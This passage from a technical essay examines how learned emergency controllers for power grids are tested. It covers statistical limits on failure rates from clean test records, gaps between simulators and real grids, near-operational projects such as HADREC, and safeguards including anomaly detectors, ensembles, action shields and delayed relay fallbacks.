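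Existing checks might still have caught many of the false readings in the load-shedding tests. Wan, Zeng and Sun kept the changes small and the values within limits, but left the grid's physical constraints to future work. They also note that the voltages at different buses constrain one another, which makes changes harder to hide. The load readings are even easier to check, because the controller can compare them with its own record of how much load it has shed. An attacker who had to satisfy all these constraints would have fewer options and would probably do less harm than the test results suggest.

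Changes over time can also reveal an attack. In the battery study, Broda-Milian and colleagues found false readings that did considerable harm and were statistically indistinguishable from genuine ones individually, but the differences between successive readings stood out. During a grid emergency, however, genuine voltages also jump within a fraction of a second. A detector that rejects sudden changes could discard the first correct readings of a fault, but allowing those changes might let false readings through at the same moment.

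## What do simulated tests say about a real grid, and what could catch the failures they miss?

A few hundred simulations without a failure can rule out frequent failures but not rare ones, and only for emergencies like those simulated. Nobody seems to have published a field trial of a learned emergency controller, so we don't know how often one would fail on a real grid. Safeguards could catch some failures, but many of these safeguards must work within a tenth of a second and without too many false alarms.

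### What a clean record proves

Suppose a controller fails in a share *p* of emergencies. It then passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that a clean record does not rule out:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Huang and colleagues ran 220 braking tests in 2019 without a failure, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 1.4% with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure. If a grid had 200 such emergencies a year, a failure rate of 1.4% would mean nearly three failures a year, and 0.1% would mean one every five years.

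The formula assumes that the tests are independent random draws from the emergencies the controller will face, but few published test sets meet that assumption. In the braking tests, the fault durations were random, but the researchers chose the other conditions, for example by changing every load by 50, 100 or 180 megawatts. Nobody knows how often a real grid would be in those conditions, so the pass rate does not show how often the controller would fail in service.

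Tests that resemble one another also provide less information. The generator controllers of Al-Refai and colleagues passed all 24 of their tests, for which the formula gives a bound of 12%. Only nine of those used unseen faults, and counting only those nine raises the bound to 28%. They covered three faults, each with three clearing times. If a controller that handles a fault at one clearing time almost always handles it at the others, there were effectively only three independent tests, and the bound is 63%.

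Statisticians roughly correct for such groups by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of tests per group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. The 960 load-shedding tests of 2019 include 32 for each fault location. If ρ were 0.5, the 960 tests would be equivalent to about 58 independent ones, and passing them all would give an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate instead of 0.3%.

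Hand-picked scenarios are still useful for finding weaknesses because they can include extremes that a random sample would rarely reach. Estimating a failure rate, however, requires random draws or importance sampling with known weights.

### The largest test so far

The test on the artificial Texas grid is far larger than the others, with 56,000 scenarios. *Toward Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes it in more detail and states that none of its fault buses or power-flow cases appeared in training.

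The paper's abstract and Huang's presentation both report that the policy outperformed the relays in 99.7% of the test scenarios, but the paper's results section gives 94.1% for the 37,038 scenarios that needed load shedding. The relays did at least as well in the remaining 2,168 of those. Even if every scenario that needed no shedding counted as a success, the total would be only 96.1%.

The policy had won 99.74% of the training scenarios. Its advantage shrank under new conditions, where the share of cases it did not win was about 20 times as large as in training. The paper does not break these cases down, so new fault locations, new power flows or longer faults could each be responsible.

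The policy shed load in only 48 (0.25%) of the 18,962 scenarios that would have recovered anyway. The paper does not report how often the policy failed the voltage recovery criterion.

The researchers chose the power-flow cases with a version of Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each variable's range into equally likely slices and draws from every slice. This represents the two summer months the data came from better than a few hand-picked load levels would. However, all 56,000 scenarios used the same model of how loads and generators behave, a practice Huang and colleagues describe as normal in the industry. More tests of this kind would make the estimate more precise for that model, but would not show what happens if the model is wrong.

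### What a sound test would include

Before training a policy, researchers should set aside some faults, operating conditions, load compositions, topologies and measurements, and use them only for testing.

Withholding a whole range of conditions from training is a harder test than withholding scattered values within it. *Knowledge-data fusion framework for frequency security assessment in low-inertia power systems* (2025) applied this harder test to models that predict frequency stability on the grid of Yunnan, a Chinese province. The training data contained no cases with 40%, 50% or 60% renewable generation. Purely data-driven models generalised poorly to those cases, but a method based on physical equations and a hybrid of the two approaches remained accurate.

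Combinations need testing too, because a policy might cope with a longer fault or a larger share of motors but not both at once. Each of the five respects can be familiar or unseen, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. With 100 random cases for each, a study would need 3,200 simulations. For each respect, it could then compare 1,600 familiar cases with 1,600 unseen ones, usually enough to distinguish a failure rate of 2% from one of 4%. At the speed of the 2019 training run on the 39-bus grid, the simulations would take less than six hours per controller.

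Tests on unseen measurement errors should include more than random noise. Chen and colleagues suggest treating an attacker's false readings as the worst case of ordinary measurement error, so testing with them is relevant even if an operator does not expect an attack.

Every case also needs one simulation with relays and one with no control, to show how hard the case is. The results should include the number of failed recoveries alongside the average reward.

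Researchers must also decide in advance how to count simulations that break down. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) tested a learned controller on a 140-bus grid by disconnecting 20 lines and 20 generators, one at a time. All the generator outages gave usable results, but the power-flow calculation found a solution for only one of the 20 line outages. The paper attributes the other 19 failures to the solver and the grid model, not the controller. That may be right, but the paper also describes those cases as heading for voltage collapse, so the test lost many of the cases in which a controller might matter most. In the 21 usable cases, both the learned controller and a simple conventional one kept the frequency at 60 hertz.

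Training the same policy several times from different random starting points shows whether a good result was luck. This matters less to an operator who tests one finished policy and never changes it. But Huang and colleagues proposed training a new policy each day, and if training results vary, a test of Monday's policy would be weak evidence of how Tuesday's will perform. Repeated training takes a lot of computing time on large grids. The Texas study describes one training run, which took about 110 hours on 840 processor cores, so five runs would have taken about 23 days.

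Published load-shedding studies usually include relays as a baseline and test new faults and loadings. Few test all five kinds of novelty, separate their effects or count failed recoveries. Studies also rarely show how much results vary between training runs.

Shared benchmarks could make these elements standard. *RL2Grid* (2025), developed with grid operators including RTE in France and 50Hertz in Germany, standardises tasks, actions and rewards, but it covers slower grid operation rather than control within seconds. Even for these tasks, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of switching controllers, calls the gap between test cases and real grids a significant challenge.

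Researchers share simulators for emergency control but apparently have no standard test. Huang and colleagues published their platform, RLGC, in 2019 and later a faster one for large grids. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a newer benchmark for power systems, cites another platform, Andes_gym. Users of RLGC choose their own faults, measurements and rewards, so two studies that use it may not be comparable. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) concluded that researchers still had to build safety benchmarks specific to power systems.

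### The gap between simulator and grid

A policy could pass an ideal simulated test and still fail in service, because the simulator differs from the grid. Huang and colleagues acknowledged these "reality gaps" in their 2019 paper and planned to adapt methods that had helped with the same problem in robotics.

Load models are a major source of error because engineers have few recorded events to fit them to. The 39-bus tests also simplified the load other than air conditioning by modelling it as constant impedance, so its power falls with the square of the voltage. At 0.7 p.u., such a load draws only 49% of its normal power, which helps the voltage recover. Many electronic devices instead keep their power constant by drawing about 43% more current at that voltage. On a grid with many such devices, a policy trained on the simpler load might shed too little.

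Solar plants and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, whose control software reacts within milliseconds. Fast simulators usually simplify this software and combine the grid's three phases into one. If real inverters reduce their output during a voltage dip and the simulated ones do not, the real grid has less support than the policy had in training. Missing relays can also make a simulator too forgiving. Without the relays that disconnect generators at low voltage, a slow voltage recovery only reduces the policy's reward, but on a real grid it could make a power station disconnect.

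Detailed simulation reduces some of these errors but takes much longer. Almada and colleagues report that an electromagnetic transient simulation, which represents all three phases, needs about half a minute of computing per simulated second on a 240-bus grid. At that speed, 3,000 tests of eight simulated seconds each would take more than eight days. Estimating a probability of one in 1,000 to within 10% requires roughly 100,000 plain samples, which would take almost a year at ten simulated seconds each.

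They used the detailed simulator to correct a fast one. For the strength of power transfer on a line with one phase disconnected, fitting the fast model to detailed simulations gave a value below the two-thirds of normal that one might naturally assume. The corrected model agreed much better with the detailed one, even for faults on other lines and with a longer disconnection. Designers of emergency controllers could use the same approach, although it only brings one model closer to another.

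Engineers can check a simulator against the real grid by simulating a recorded fault and comparing the voltages. But the recording cannot fully test a policy, because the policy was not controlling the grid when the fault happened. Once the policy sheds load in the simulation, the recorded voltages no longer show what should happen next.

### How close learned controllers have come to real use

Some researchers have used real utilities' software and data. PSERC, a US university research centre for power systems, trained a controller for generator voltage in PSS/E, a simulator that utilities use for planning. PSERC reports fast, stable voltage recovery on a 9-bus grid and an artificial 2,000-bus Texas grid.

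Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023) describes the project that probably came closest to operation. The project ran from 2019 to 2022 and included several researchers from the 300-bus and Texas studies. PacifiCorp, a utility in the western United States, supplied 30 planning cases and 1,008 snapshots from its control-room software. The team tested its controllers on a 20,000-bus model and connected them to a commercial monitoring tool.

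The laboratory reports that the learned controller responded about 20% faster than current industrial practice and disconnected 70% less generation. These figures come from a single case study in Huang's presentation, in which the controller disconnected one 300-megawatt generator and conventional protection disconnected eight generators totaling about 1,000 megawatts. The example is encouraging but gives almost no information about how often the controller would fail. The laboratory describes the 20,000-bus grid as a "real-world" system because the model and data came from real operations. It does not describe the controller operating any equipment, and it lists no follow-on funding.

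Fast control based on measurements from across a grid has been used in the field, though not with a learned policy. Sandia National Laboratories reports what it calls the first successful demonstration in North America of wide-area control with real-time feedback from synchronised sensors. The design included a supervisory system to ensure that the controller would "Do No Harm". The demonstration suggests that the sensors and communication links a learned controller would need can work in practice, and it sets a precedent for supervising such a controller. It does not show how a neural network would respond to an unfamiliar fault.

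### Recognising an unfamiliar state

One possible safeguard is a detector that checks whether the current measurements resemble the training data. Checking each reading separately is not enough, because a combination can be strange when every reading in it is normal. A common measure that accounts for this is the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where *x* is the list of current readings, μ their average in training, and Σ a matrix that describes how much the readings varied and how closely they moved together.

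Suppose two neighbouring voltages had a correlation of 0.95 in training. D is about 1 when both are one standard deviation above average, but 6.3 when one is a standard deviation above and the other a standard deviation below, although neither reading is unusual alone. Calculating D takes far less than a tenth of a second.

False alarms limit the detector's use during an emergency. A policy that acts every 0.1 seconds makes 80 decisions in an eight-second event. If the detector raised a false alarm on 1% of them, independently, 55% of events would have at least one. Waiting for three alarms in a row would make false alarms rare but would delay the response by another 0.2 seconds. Successive errors are also unlikely to be independent.

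The detector must learn what is normal from simulated emergencies, because one trained only on a healthy grid would raise an alarm at every fault. Even then, it would miss some dangerous cases. For example, if the motors stall more easily than in training, the voltages may look just like those in training until the stalling begins.

Research on related detection tasks suggests what speed and accuracy are possible. On a 30-bus grid, *A Learning-Driven Stochastic Hybrid System Framework for Detecting Unobservable Contingencies* (2025) identified line outages, control failures and measurement failures with 95% to 98.33% accuracy in 0.02 to 1 second. The fastest detections would leave time to change the policy's next action, but the slowest would come ten decisions late. The method sorts events into known categories, so these figures do not show how well it would recognise an event that fits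 none of them.

Unfamiliar conditions are easier to look for before a fault. The framework in *Semi-Supervised Multi-Task Learning Based Framework for Power System Security Assessment* (2024) compares each new topology with the training data to determine whether its stability predictor needs new simulations and retraining. An emergency controller could have a similar check on topology and loading. There would be minutes or hours to respond, and a false alarm would use some computing time or an operator's attention. Huang similarly argues that a trustworthy controller should identify its limitations and alert operators in advance.

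### Measuring disagreement

Another safeguard is an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained separately for the same task. On familiar cases they should give similar answers, because training pushed them all towards good ones. On unfamiliar cases nothing forces them to agree, so disagreement is a warning. With *M* policies that propose shedding a₁, …, a_M at a bus, a simple measure is the variance

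u = (1/M) · Σₘ (aₘ − ā)²

where ā is their average proposal. The 300-bus policy takes 0.009 seconds per decision, so five such policies would need 0.045 seconds even if they ran one after another.

*A critical review of data-driven transient stability assessment of power systems* (2021) says that ensembles make stability predictions more reliable. This is evidence that combining networks reduces errors, not that disagreement among them reveals the errors that remain. Networks trained in the same simulator also share its mistakes. If the simulated motors stall at too low a voltage, all five policies may agree to shed too little load.

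An uncertainty estimate is useful only with a rule for acting on it. Cremer and Strbac (2019), in *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment*, trained classifiers to estimate the probability that a grid is insecure, then chose the prediction with the lowest expected cost. This reduced risk in tests on data from the French transmission grid and on a 6-bus grid, but the tests measured steady-state security.

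The same reasoning applies to load shedding. If shedding 100 megawatts now would prevent a possible loss of 5,000, shedding reduces the expected loss whenever the probability of that larger loss is above 2%. The probability estimate must therefore be accurate at low values, because shedding is right at 3% but not at 1%. A controller that follows this rule would shed load unnecessarily in most cases near the threshold.

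### Simulating an action before taking it

A controller can also simulate its proposed action and reject it if the predicted voltages are too low. This works well in slower grid tasks, where Malik's shield and similar checks have several minutes to run. In an emergency, the check would have less than a tenth of a second to predict the next few seconds. The detailed simulator that Almada and colleagues describe would take two minutes to simulate four seconds.

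Neural networks that imitate a simulator are much faster than the simulator itself. In *Uncertainty-Aware Transient Stability-Constrained Preventive Redispatch* (2024), one such network predicted how generator angles move after a disturbance, with a mean error of 5.67%. The same relative error in a voltage near 0.9 p.u. would be about 0.05 p.u., which is the difference between the recovery criterion's 0.9 and 0.95 p.u. requirements.

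These networks can also fail on unfamiliar faults. *Universal Transient Stability Analysis* (2025) tested several on the 39-bus grid with two or three simultaneous outages, which were absent from training. For two networks with memory, the mean squared error was about 13 and 30 times as high as for single outages, so typical errors were roughly four to five times as large. The paper's own, larger model did much better, and its errors on unstable cases rose by less than 0.01. A learned simulator may be a usable check, but it also needs to be tested on unseen faults. These results are for generator angles and may not carry over to stalled motors.

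A safety check that relies on an inaccurate grid model could approve bad actions and reject good ones. In the 2019 load-shedding tests, model predictive control (MPC), a conventional method, nearly matched the learned policy when its model was accurate. When the actual stall settings were 10% higher than those in the model, MPC performed worse than the learned policy in 91% of 233 cases.

The harm from wrongly rejecting an action depends on what the shield does instead. In slower tasks, it can usually do nothing for one step without much harm, but after a fault, each rejected action leaves stalled motors connected for at least another 0.1 seconds. A safer design would replace the rejected action with a plan that operators had already simulated in detail for similar faults.

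### Falling back on relays

The simplest fallback is to keep the existing under-voltage relays but make them wait longer before acting, as Huang and colleagues did in the Texas study. The policy acts first, and if the voltage stays low, the relays shed load. This fallback does not need to recognise an unfamiliar state or predict anything. The researchers included the relays in the training simulator so that the policy could learn to coordinate with them.

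They used another simple rule, an action mask, to prevent needless shedding. It compares the voltage with the recovery requirements and blocks actions that appear unnecessary, which may help explain why the policy shed load needlessly in so few tests. The mask adds almost no delay, but false readings can cause errors in the mask as easily as in the policy.

Delayed relays are a limited backup. If a relay stage that normally acts after 0.5 seconds is delayed by another 0.5 seconds, it would shed load one second after the fault clears. The recovery criterion requires voltage to be above 0.9 p.u. within 0.5 seconds of clearing, so the relay cannot prevent a violation, though it may prevent a collapse. Relays also cannot reconnect customers if the policy has shed too much load.

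A faster alternative is to switch from the policy to the relays as soon as a detector raises an alarm. The HADREC team built a controller that switches between learned and rule-based control and tested it on the 2,000-bus Texas grid, with 110 base cases and some extreme faults that were not in training. The laboratory reports that the controller met the design goals but does not say how often it switched needlessly.

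In the Texas results, the relays did at least as well as the policy in 2,168 cases, and the policy did better in the other 34,870. Even if such a detector recognised all 2,168, it would make more needless switches to the relays than useful ones unless its false-alarm rate were below about 6%. At a 10% rate, it would switch to the relays in 3,487 cases where the policy would have done better.

Switching to the relays could still be worthwhile if the policy's failures were much more serious than the relays' extra load shedding. In one Texas test, a false alarm would have made things worse, because the policy shed about 1,300 megawatts and restored the voltage, while the relays shed more than 1,750 and did not. The benefit of a correct alarm is harder to estimate, because the study does not report how badly the policy did in the cases it lost, or how many of them the relays could have handled.
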